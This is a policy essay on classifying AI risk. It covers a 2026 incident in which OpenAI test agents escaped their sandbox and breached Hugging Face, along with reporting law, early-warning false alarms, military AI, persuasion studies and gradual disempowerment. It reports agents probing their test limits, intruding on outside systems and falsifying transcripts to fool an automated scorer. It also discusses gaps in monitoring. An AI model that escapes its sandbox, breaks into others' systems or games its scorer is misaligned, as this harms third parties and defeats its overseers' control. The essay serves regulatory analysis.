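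The Commission also told Soares that providers' duties last "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of its main training run. This is a good argument if the developer later releases the model, because the Office can then examine how the developer trained and tested it. The argument is weaker if the developer never releases the model, since the developer may never legally become its provider.

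The Commission has a better argument in this case because GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI sells that model, although its agents ran without the usual safeguards in the test. They copied some private data from Hugging Face and helped to fill the message board. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market in July, the Commission could argue that OpenAI had to manage the model's systemic risks wherever it was running. OpenAI could reply that the internal model did most of the damage, but it would still have duties for GPT-5.6 Sol.

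Even if the Commission is right about the law, its strongest remedies may not help much. The Office can restrict a model in the EU, have it withdrawn or order a recall, but OpenAI had stopped all use of the internal model by 25 July, before the Office could enforce anything. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that the more important question is which powers could prevent further incidents. He suggested that regulators might restrict models' internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems.

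The AI Office has continued to question both companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked them how many incidents they had had, where these affected the EU and what they had changed as a result. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. None of this is a finding that either company broke the law.

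### Whether OpenAI had to report the incident

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
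- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Hugging Face break-in does not clearly fit any of them. Nobody was hurt, and a site for sharing AI models is probably not critical infrastructure. Stolen data and rebuilt servers might count as serious harm to property, and exposed personal data could raise a rights issue, but OpenAI could contest both.

The case for reporting is much easier to make under the Code of Practice. The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches and a 15-day deadline for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI signed the Code, but a developer that had refused, as Meta did, could more easily argue that a break-in without lasting damage was not serious.

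OpenAI notified the EU authorities. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, published in the legal journal Lawfare, that the AI Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones. Suppose instead that the unreleased model had acted alone, reached the internet and looked around without taking anything. OpenAI could have said that the incident was not serious and that the model had never been on the market. Regulators would still have had good reason to want a report, because the same model might do real damage a week later.

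OpenAI's other incidents show how uncertain the reporting duty is. OpenAI filed a report about the German wiki, where its agents stole nothing, but the Commission would not say when the report arrived, and neither of them has explained which obligation the report fell under. In May, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Soares writes that the Commission has admitted OpenAI did not file the report the Act required for that incident. If the Commission considers that report mandatory, it is applying the duty to testing more broadly than its official's remark about enforcement suggests.

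A duty to report also works only if the company notices the incident. Outside researchers found the wiki, and Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now largely decide how, when and what to report after such breakouts.

### California's rules on incidents and internal use

California officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The agents attacked without supervision and evaded their developer's control, but the harm was far below the law's minimum for a catastrophe. The law also has a separate list of reportable incidents, which includes loss of control only if it causes death or injury.

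One item on that list comes closer. Like New York's law, SB 53 requires developers to report a model's deception if it materially increases catastrophic risk and no test was designed to provoke it. ExploitGym was designed to provoke hacking, not deception, and some agents falsified their transcripts. But the falsifications were small and meant to fool an automated scorer, so the state would have had trouble showing that they materially increased catastrophic risk.

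SB 53 covers internal use through the risk summaries that large developers send to the state, but it is unclear whether testing counts as use. Even if it does, developers can report only what they know, and OpenAI did not know until 20 July that its agents had broken into another company.

GovAI recommends that governments require companies to report near misses, as well as incidents in training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious cases and some legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. A near-miss rule would have applied to the 27 June alert, two weeks before the break-in. It would also produce many reports about trivial cheating, so a regulator would need a threshold, such as an agent gaining internet access that its developer has not allowed.

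Ordinary law applies to an intrusion no matter how the model is classified. Bot Mutiny reports that a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime law, and that OpenAI calls the case completely without merit. Such a suit can compensate victims and may deter carelessness, but it begins only after the harm has happened.

### Danger before there is a use

The first message-board note appeared on 12 May, during training, and OpenAI raised the decisive alert 68 days later, on 19 July. The internal model had no customer or release date during that time. A use-case tier cannot apply this early. Classifying the model by capability has to wait until the developer has tested it, and the agents may already have escaped their test environment by then.

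Training compute is known early enough, but it only indicates that a model may be powerful. The previous model's results are probably a better guide. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of its models' written reasoning in all training and testing that involves tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This rule classifies models by capability before release, and it controls how staff may run a model rather than who may buy it. A law could do the same, but regulators would have to rely on the developer's estimate of a half-trained model's ability.

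### What the setting contributed

Much of what went wrong in July was due to the setting rather than the model. The agents shared credentials for the package store, which was connected to the internet. OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of most of its staff's coding agents, but not of the agents in these tests. Dubach points out that the incident involved a system of agents, in which tools, permissions, network access and monitoring all mattered.

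OpenAI later measured how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software that surround it in ChatGPT. That is strong evidence that the same model can be far more dangerous in one setting than in another. It does not make the customer setting safe, especially when a company runs very large numbers of agents. Suppose 1% of agents would attack outside systems in the test setting and 0.01% in the customer setting. Among 20,000 agents, the expected number of attackers falls from 200 to 2, but if the agents act independently, the chance of at least one is still

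1 − (1 − 0.0001)^20,000 ≈ 0.86.

One may be enough if it can post its method where others will find it.

OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is plausible but probably somewhat optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring after studying this incident. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

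The model mattered too, since a much weaker one would probably have stayed inside the same sandbox. Agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol ran in the same tests, but agents based on the internal model carried out the main break-in. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to work with other agents. It found that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment had become more common during a training run that contributed to this model.

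Use-case tiers and capability categories don't fully cover these facts about the setting. A list of uses covers a system's purpose but not whether its agents share a password, and a capability score is the same whether or not anyone is monitoring the model. Rules on isolation, permissions and monitoring would address these facts directly. Capability could then determine how strict the rules should be, since few people would want a start-up to guard a weak chatbot as closely as a model that could break into other companies' systems.

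OpenAI expects many other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach capabilities comparable to this model's soon. Keeping such a model internal does not make it safe, since a model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage in July. But keeping it internal could exempt it from any law that applies only once a model is sold or released, so companies might have the fewest legal duties for their most capable models.

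## AI in power grids, nuclear command and weapons

The Hugging Face break-in required a very capable model. A much weaker program can contribute to a catastrophe if people connect it to a power grid or a missile force, because the danger then comes mostly from where the program is used.

### The false alarm of September 1983

On 26 September 1983, Oko, the Soviet Union's satellite early-warning system, indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile from Montana, and then four more. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had ten minutes to decide whether the attack was real. He decided it was a false alarm. His briefings had led him to expect a massive strike, not five missiles, and ground radar showed nothing.

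A satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected off cloud tops for missile launches. The Soviet military had begun using Oko in late 1982, before it was fully ready. The broadcaster RFE/RL reports that a program meant to filter out such reflections failed. Engineers later rewrote the software.

Oko was crude software with one narrow job, and the same fault in a weather satellite would only have made a cloud map inaccurate. Oko's error was dangerous because the system automatically sent its alerts to the Soviet General Staff at a time when relations with the United States were very bad.

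It is uncertain how close the incident came to causing a war, because Soviet leaders would still have had to order a response if Petrov had confirmed the attack. Similar errors had happened before. In 1960 an American radar mistook the rising moon for a Soviet missile. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes how American missile crews received a warning of a massive Soviet strike in November 1979 and prepared to launch.

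No capability threshold would flag a system like Oko. The AI companies' thresholds concern abilities such as helping people make weapons, hacking computers or automating AI research, and a missile detector has none of these. A modern replacement would probably fall far below the compute thresholds too. Suppose it has 50 million parameters and its developer trains it on 10 billion small pieces of satellite images. With the formula for language models as a rough guide, its training compute is

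6 × (5 × 10^7) × (1 × 10^10) = 3 × 10^18.

The EU's presumption of systemic risk begins at a figure about three million times higher.

### Safety components in critical infrastructure

A list of high-risk uses can cover even weak AI systems, because a legislator can include the power grid without knowing anything about the model. South Korea's list, for example, includes energy, water and nuclear facilities.

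The critical infrastructure entry in Annex III of the EU's AI Act covers AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret this as covering only systems that directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, for example by detecting dangerous conditions, stopping equipment safely or supervising another safety system. They exclude tools that only inform people or improve efficiency.

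| Sector | High-risk in the draft | Not high-risk in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies to support decisions on grid stability or shutdown | Forecasting demand; warning operators of likely outages |
| Water | Sensing pressure; predicting sewage overflows that affect drinking water | No example |
| Gas | No example | Predicting pipeline maintenance where separate safety systems keep working |
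| Heating | No example | Patrol robots that can only detect problems |
| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights; spotting heavy objects on weak bridges | Analysing traffic flow without changing the signals |
| Digital infrastructure | Controlling fire alarms in cloud computing centres | Predicting network load |

The class also depends on who uses the system, which is high-risk only if an EU country has designated its operator as critical under a separate directive. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, points out that the same system is outside the class when any other operator uses it. This makes some sense, because the failure of a small utility usually affects fewer people. But a designated operator doesn't have to tell its suppliers about its status, so a supplier may not know whether its product is high-risk. The Commission responds that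 suppliers can choose to comply anyway, and that operators can demand compliance in their contracts.

The entry doesn't cover safety components for nuclear energy production, because the directive leaves nuclear matters to separate treaties and EU laws. Only a nuclear plant's electricity equipment could be covered. Nuclear regulators already impose their own strict rules, but this part of the AI Act adds nothing to them.

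### Tools that only warn an operator

The 1983 alarm shows a weakness in how the draft treats warning tools. The draft excludes, for example, a system that predicts outages and alerts the grid control centre, where an operator can then switch loads. The European Commission reasons that the tool does not act by itself, is one of several precautions, and would not cause an outage if its warning were wrong.

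Oko did not act by itself either. A false warning can do harm when someone believes it and acts on it. For example, an operator might cut power to a district to prevent an outage that was never coming. A tool that misses a real problem can also do harm if operators have learned to rely on it.

Another excluded tool forecasts grid imbalances, for example at 15-minute intervals. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability and cause problems with the electricity supply, but it finds no direct link between the system and potential harm. This is hard to reconcile with its general test, under which a system can be a safety component solely because its failure would endanger people. The Commission seems to give that test very little weight in the infrastructure chapter.

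The draft's two examples of anomaly detection are also nearly identical, and a provider could probably describe the same product as either one. A tool that finds anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as shutdown, but not if a human operator checks the anomalies and the tool merely "enriches" the operator's decision.

There is a good argument for keeping the high-risk class small. A control room may have dozens of forecasts and dashboards, and if all of them were classified as high-risk, operators might hesitate to add another useful warning. A better test is how much operators would rely on the tool in an emergency, although a provider may find that hard to predict before sale.

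The Commission also wants providers to consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm. That is reasonable at the time of classification, but an operator may later retire the backup without telling the provider. Tools used only for cybersecurity are also outside the entry, even if they monitor a power company's network for intruders.

### The AI Act's military exclusion

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems that companies or governments sell, put into service or use exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. An EU country's own version of Oko would therefore have no risk class under the Act. The Act's recitals justify the exclusion on the grounds that national security is the member states' responsibility and that international law is the better framework for military AI.

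The word "exclusively" keeps many dual-use products within the Act. Suppose a company sells the same drone-detection system to power stations and to an army. The system's civilian purpose brings it under the Act, and protecting the perimeter of electricity infrastructure is one of the Commission's examples of a high-risk use. The army's own use is still excluded, as is a version made only for the army. If someone such as the police later uses that version for a civilian purpose, it falls under the Act and they must make sure that it complies.

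Article 2(3) mentions AI systems but not general-purpose models. A developer that sells a model throughout the EU should therefore keep its duties on systemic risk even if a defence ministry is one of its customers. Meeting those duties could reveal faults in the model, but the developer may know nothing about the command centre where the ministry installs it.

### American rules for national-security uses

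In October 2024 the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) set out a separate list of AI uses for US national-security agencies. It banned some uses and classed others as "high-impact", requiring agencies to assess and monitor them more closely. *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies, says the classes reflected risks to national security, human rights and federal staff.

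One of the bans prohibited agencies from using AI to remove a human from actions critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. A warning system informs that decision, so on a natural reading the ban would have stopped an agency from replacing an officer in Petrov's position with AI.

The framework no longer appears to be in force. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, rescinds the memorandum behind the framework, along with its "associated guidance". The privacy group EPIC objects in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the new memorandum contains no comparable framework.

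Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees more caution in this memorandum and in the executive order on AI security from the same week. But EPIC's criticism fits the memorandum's text better on the classification of uses. The memorandum requires military AI to be reliable and controllable, and it forbids using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unauthorised or unlawful surveillance. However, it does not mention nuclear weapons and has no class of high-impact uses. It gave officials until early September to write a new policy and a classified annex, so some of the old bans may remain in documents the public can't read.

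The memorandum also tells agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. Armed forces have good reason to want this, but it means a developer who discovers a dangerous fault after delivery can't simply withdraw the model. That problem matters more now that strong general models are entering military networks. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) reports agreements with eight leading AI companies to use their technology on classified networks.

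Pentagon directive 3000.09 governs autonomous weapons. The 2012 version, quoted by the science-policy organisation FAS, defines such a weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. The definition depends on which decisions people leave to the weapon, so a weapon with very simple software can qualify.

The June memorandum also ordered this directive to be updated within 90 days, but no new version appears to be public. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) expressed concern about any revision that shortened testing or limited operators' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. A bill in Congress would write some of the testing rules into law, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

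### International commitments

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is not legally binding and does not provide for inspections. It is still useful because it rejects the most dangerous arrangement, a launch without any human decision. It also did not require either country to reveal how its warning systems work.

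However, the statement covers only the decision, not the information behind it. Humans controlled the decision in 1983, so the Soviet Union could have honoured such a commitment even while Oko was falsely reporting an attack. The American framework's ban addressed this danger better because it also covered the steps that inform a decision.

Countries have made less progress on autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026 a UN conference in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on an agreement to begin by the end of 2026. Seven countries had proposed starting negotiations, including Brazil, whose AI bill would ban autonomous weapons.

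The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can stop an agreement. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Activists also blamed the United States for weakening the text. An accord would probably not govern nuclear command, because the convention concerns conventional weapons.

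The countries would also have to agree on which weapons to cover. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and that people often confuse semi-autonomous and supervised weapons with fully autonomous ones.

### Reliability as a capability

One could object that reliability is itself a capability. Oko could not reliably tell missiles from sunlight, so in that sense it lacked the capability to detect missiles. If so, better tests of models might prevent these accidents without any list of settings.

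Capability testing might have found the fault if testers had shown Oko enough sunlit clouds. But capability thresholds flag models that have dangerous abilities, and Oko failed because it lacked an ability it needed. A test for accidents needs a minimum score, which nobody can set without knowing what the system will be used for. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, judged that the Russian system could detect a massive attack but could not be relied on to detect individual launches. Whether that is good enough depends on what commanders plan to do after an alarm.

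Even an excellent score can mislead. Suppose a warning system checks for missiles every ten minutes, or 52,560 times a year, and raises a false alarm once in a million checks. The expected number of false alarms a year is

52,560 × 10^−6 ≈ 0.053,

or about one every 19 years. Suppose also that the chance of a real attack is one in a thousand each year, and that the system would always detect it. The share of alarms that are real is then

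0.001 / (0.001 + 0.053) ≈ 0.02.

Although the system is almost never wrong on any single check, about 98% of its alarms would be false because real attacks are so rare. No test of the model measures how rare they are.

It would also be hard to prove that the error rate is so low. If the true rate is p, the chance of passing n independent tests without a false alarm is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so n clean tests give 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million clean tests, equivalent to 57 years of normal operation. After one clean year, they could be confident only that the system would average fewer than about three false alarms a year.

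Simulations are much faster, but they contain only the situations that someone thought to include. The White House memorandum defines reliability as performing without failure "under given conditions", while robustness includes performing well outside the intended conditions. Three million simulated clear nights would be good evidence that a system is reliable on clear nights, but no evidence of how it would handle sunlit clouds.

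### What a model test leaves out

The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, as FAS quotes it, lists many causes of failure besides coding errors, including human error, poor interaction between people and machines, degraded communications and enemy cyberattacks. Someone assessing a particular control room would need to know how long operators have to decide, whether they feel free to ignore an alarm, and whether they have a second source of information.

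The second source can matter more than the quality of the first. Suppose the warning system raises an alarm only when two detectors agree, and each is wrong once in a million checks. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on the same check with a probability of

10^−6 × 10^−6 = 10^−12,

or about once in 19 million years. If both use the same model or the same satellite images, they may fail together, and the second detector adds very little. Separate tests of the two detectors could give identical scores in both cases.

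The Soviet Union apparently learned this lesson. The year after the false alarm, it began using a satellite in a different orbit to watch the American missile fields from a second angle, so that reflected sunlight would not trigger false warnings from both satellites at once.

A law could require safeguards such as an independent second source and a long trial alongside the old equipment before anyone acts on the new system's alarms, and inspectors can check these on site. Model tests would still help by showing operators when to distrust the system. Petrov was readier to doubt Oko because he had worked on its software and knew it was new. An officer who knew only that it had passed its tests might have believed the alarm.

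## Mass persuasion and gradual loss of human influence

A faulty warning system could cause a disaster in minutes, but other dangers could build up over years from ordinary, permitted uses of AI, even if no model ever crosses a capability threshold. Chatbots could shift the opinions of millions of people, institutions could stop needing people, and thousands of products that share one model could fail at the same time.

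### Disagreement over persuasion

The EU's AI Act deals with persuasion mainly as a use. Article 5 bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. The Act's recitals justify the ban by saying that such techniques impair people's autonomy and free choice. Annex III classes systems intended to influence elections as high-risk. The Code of Practice also requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess the risk of harmful manipulation.

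The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework graded models on persuasion, along with cybersecurity, weapons and autonomy. OpenAI dropped the persuasion category in April 2025 and said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. According to Fortune (2025), it would also monitor released models for violations. Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that persuasion was no longer even on the company's list of areas for further research.

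OpenAI has since brought the risk back in a limited form. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the Californian and European rules, lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk and gives election interference as an example. It sets three tiers of capability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may work better for manipulation than testing beforehand. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was also revising the Preparedness Framework. No new version appears to be public, so persuasion could still return to the framework.

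Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. A model reaches this threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe expected harm beyond what would occur without generative AI. In April 2026 the company still called the threshold exploratory. It recommended only moderate protection against theft for such a model, because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself.

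Google DeepMind (2026) has also described how it tests for manipulation. Researchers record people's attitudes, then randomly assign them to non-AI material, an AI explicitly instructed to steer them, or an AI without such instructions. Afterwards they measure attitudes and behaviour again. They assess how well manipulation works and how prone the model is to attempt it.

A test like this can warn a developer before release, which monitoring cannot do. Monitoring better shows who uses a model for persuasion and how many people they reach. But a company can monitor only its own service, and nobody can monitor every copy of a model whose weights are public.

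### Experiments on political persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments so far. In these, 76,977 UK adults each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

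The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinion by 11.76 points. GPT-4.5 moved it by 10.51 points and Grok 3 by 9.05, although both models were probably much larger than GPT-4o. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and between 36% and 42% of their effect remained a month later.

Many of the same researchers later compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The models were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ordinary members of the public could earn a £10 bonus, while the other human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

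| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human message length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

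Most of the effect had faded when the team contacted participants again after five to ten months. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A shift of 1.9 points from one short chat is still notable after so long. But the participants were paid, and few people outside a study would spend 14 minutes typing to a stranger about government policy.

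AI also changed what people did. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by 21.3 pence on average, compared with 6.6 pence for professional canvassers, though neither effect was detectable about four and a half months later. In a separate study, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with AI made people 12.8 points more likely to sign a petition. The models and methods that changed opinions most did not reliably change behaviour most. A developer that measures only changes in opinion could therefore misjudge which of its models is best at getting people to act.

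### Why the classes catch only part of it

Article 5's ban suits a system that deceives people or exploits their weaknesses. But in the 2025 experiments, giving people facts and evidence worked best, ahead of storytelling and appeals to moral values. A campaign could use this strategy without any subliminal technique, and much of what its chatbot said might be true. The EU's high-risk class would apply to a chatbot whose purpose was to sway voters, but a general assistant that slightly favored one side would have no such purpose.

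Compute thresholds also miss persuasive systems. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated that ten times more training compute adds only 1.59 points of persuasion. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after pretraining. The researchers also tested Llama 3.1-8B, a small model trained with about 7.5 × 10^23 operations, roughly a thirteenth of the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. When a second model chose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn, Llama's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, similar to that of an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The second model was itself a version of GPT-4o, so the combined system did not rely on a small model alone, but a regulator who tested only Llama would have underestimated how persuasive the system was.

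A good persuasion test would solve these problems but would still leave out how many people use the model. To see why this matters, compare two hypothetical chatbots. A campaign's chatbot reaches 2% of adults and moves each of them by 12.9 points, so average opinion moves by

0.02 × 12.9 ≈ 0.26 points.

Half of all adults use a general assistant with a slight lean, which moves each of them by only 1 point:

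0.5 × 1 = 0.5 points.

The assistant moves public opinion about twice as far as the campaign's chatbot, but any sensible threshold would flag the chatbot first. If several companies' assistants lean the same way, their effects could add up even though each company's tests find very little. The lean might also matter more over time because people use assistants every week, but researchers have not established whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect.

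### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Persuasion is one part of a broader worry. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence even if no AI system ever seizes power and each one does what its owner wants. The core of the argument runs as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation.
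2. AI reduces that need by doing the same work.
3. Each replacement is reasonable by itself, because AI is cheaper or better and anyone who refuses it falls behind.
4. Losses of influence in one institution make losses in others more likely.
5. Together, the replacements may therefore leave people unable to influence the institutions they depend on.

The best evidence for the first premise comes from states funded largely by oil revenue. Their governments depend less on taxpayers, and their citizens tend to take less part in politics. Security forces are another example, because even a dictator needs soldiers and police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government with automated forces would not face that check.

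The third premise explains why nobody needs to intend the outcome. A firm that has people check every decision is slower than a rival that doesn't. Workers also have less reason to learn a skill if they expect AI to take it over, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes using AI more attractive.

The fourth premise is that some remedies move the problem elsewhere. If AI takes most jobs, a government could tax AI companies and give everyone an income. People would then depend for their living on a state that no longer relied on them for revenue.

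Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people are comfortable, perhaps richer than today, but have little say in how society develops. In the worse one, people can't compete with AI-run businesses for land and energy, and they struggle to meet basic needs. The paper suggests ways to measure the trend but doesn't measure how far it has gone, so it is more a reason to watch for the danger than evidence that it is under way.

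### Replies to the argument

Earlier technologies also destroyed jobs, and people moved into new ones. Kulveit and colleagues argue that those technologies took over narrow tasks, whereas AI may come to compete with people in nearly all mental work. This distinction is fair, but the word "nearly" matters, because people will keep some bargaining power if some essential work still needs them.

A stronger reply is that votes and legal rights don't depend on people being useful. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one while earning a great deal from oil and gas. This suggests that strong institutions can outlast a government's need for its citizens' taxes. However, Norway still needs its people to staff its hospitals, courts and army. AI could reduce all of those needs at once, which no country has yet experienced.

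People might also notice what was happening and stop it, or one institution might restrain another. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the links between institutions can work against people too. The tobacco industry, for example, used its wealth to influence government policy and public attitudes for decades. Countries that limited AI might also fall behind those that didn't, so limits would probably have to be international.

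*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in this scenario and a related one. It points out that both assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. A political backlash or a failing economy could interrupt that progress. This possibility mainly casts doubt on the extreme outcomes, because the early steps require only that employers and governments keep buying systems that work.

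### Why no single replacement looks dangerous

A government might have 50 benefits offices that each give 80% of their casework to AI. The EU lists assessing eligibility for public benefits as a high-risk use, so each system would have to meet requirements on data, accuracy and human oversight. All 50 could meet them, and claimants could get faster and fairer decisions.

Before the change, a strike by half the caseworkers would have stopped many payments, and a minister would have needed hundreds of officials to cooperate in cutting off a political opponent's supporters. Afterwards, the cooperation of a few supervisors might be enough. No assessment would record this shift, because no single office caused it. The oversight requirement helps somewhat, since a supervisor can still refuse an unlawful order, but a few supervisors are easier to replace than a whole workforce. Many other AI systems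 that replace workers, such as those that do a company's accounts, fall under no high-risk class.

The capability categories that come closest to covering gradual loss of influence are the companies' thresholds for automated AI research, which describe a model that can replace the developer's own researchers. None of the three main frameworks has a threshold for replacing accountants, teachers or civil servants. Adding one would give an early warning, but it would measure what a model can do, and people would lose influence only once employers used the model. Even a model much too weak to do every office job could take away a good deal of people's influence if employers used it everywhere.

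### Many products that fail together

Correlated failure means that many deployments fail at the same time for the same reason. A faulty update, security flaw, outage or government order can affect every product built on a model. When the US Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models in June 2026, every business that had built on them lost them at the same time, however carefully it had designed its own product.

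Imagine 1,000 food distributors that plan their deliveries with AI. Delivery planning is not a listed use, and a failure at one firm is a minor problem because shops can order from another. Each firm's system fails on 1% of days, so on average 10 firms fail per day. How much the number varies from day to day depends on how closely their failures are linked:

SD = √(n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]).

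SD is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. The number of firms is n, the chance that a given firm fails is p, and the correlation between two firms' failures is ρ. If every failure comes from the underlying model, and different models fail independently, ρ is roughly the chance that two firms picked at random use the same model. That chance is the sum of the models' squared market shares.

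| How the firms choose models | ρ | SD, in firms | Typical bad day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each uses a different model | 0 | 3 | Around 15 to 20 firms fail |
| Four models with equal shares | 0.25 | 50 | 250 firms fail |
| All use one model | 1 | 99 | All 1,000 fail |

In the last case every firm fails on the same three or four days a year, and shops have nobody else to order from. Yet each firm's own assessment shows the same 1% failure rate in all three cases. A test of the model also gives the same result whether one firm uses it or a thousand do. Some firms may have bought a backup from a second supplier without knowing that the backup runs on the same model.

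The EU's rules for general-purpose models partly address this, because the Commission can consider how many businesses and people use a model when it decides whether the model poses systemic risk. But a count of 10,000 business users doesn't show whether they are hairdressers or most of a country's food distributors, or whether they could manage without the model for a week.

### How to measure total reliance

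To detect these dangers, a regulator would have to add up figures across products, companies and sectors. The table's measures of gradual disempowerment draw on those that Kulveit and colleagues propose.

| Danger | What to count |
|---|---|
| Mass persuasion | How many people discuss public issues with each model and how often; which way it moves them; how much of the effect lasts |
| Gradual disempowerment | AI's share of economic output, separate from labour and capital; the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI; AI spending that nobody supervises; AI's role in lawmaking, courts and security forces |
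| Correlated failure | The share of each essential service that relies on each model, directly or through suppliers; how long the service can run without it; whether the backup uses the same model |

Much of this information already exists, but it is split between companies. A developer knows which companies buy access to its model but may not know what they use it for. A distributor may not know which model its supplier uses, even though it knows how it plans its own deliveries. Regulators could require suppliers of essential services to disclose the underlying model, which would cost little compared with a full risk assessment.

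Gradual disempowerment is harder to measure because the same amount of AI can help people or displace them. A hospital where doctors check their diagnoses with AI might spend as much on it as a hospital that has dismissed most of its doctors. Kulveit and colleagues list this distinction as an open research question. One practical approach would be to ask how long an institution could operate without its AI, and how long it could operate if its staff refused to work. An agency could test the first by switching its AI off for a day. This could show that the staff no longer know how to do the work, which an assessment of the AI system would not reveal.

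## What each approach captures, and the arguments for each

Use-case tiers and capability categories miss different dangers. The table compares the main laws and company frameworks as they stood in December 2026. A danger counts as caught if a law or framework requires someone to look for it, even if they don't prevent it.

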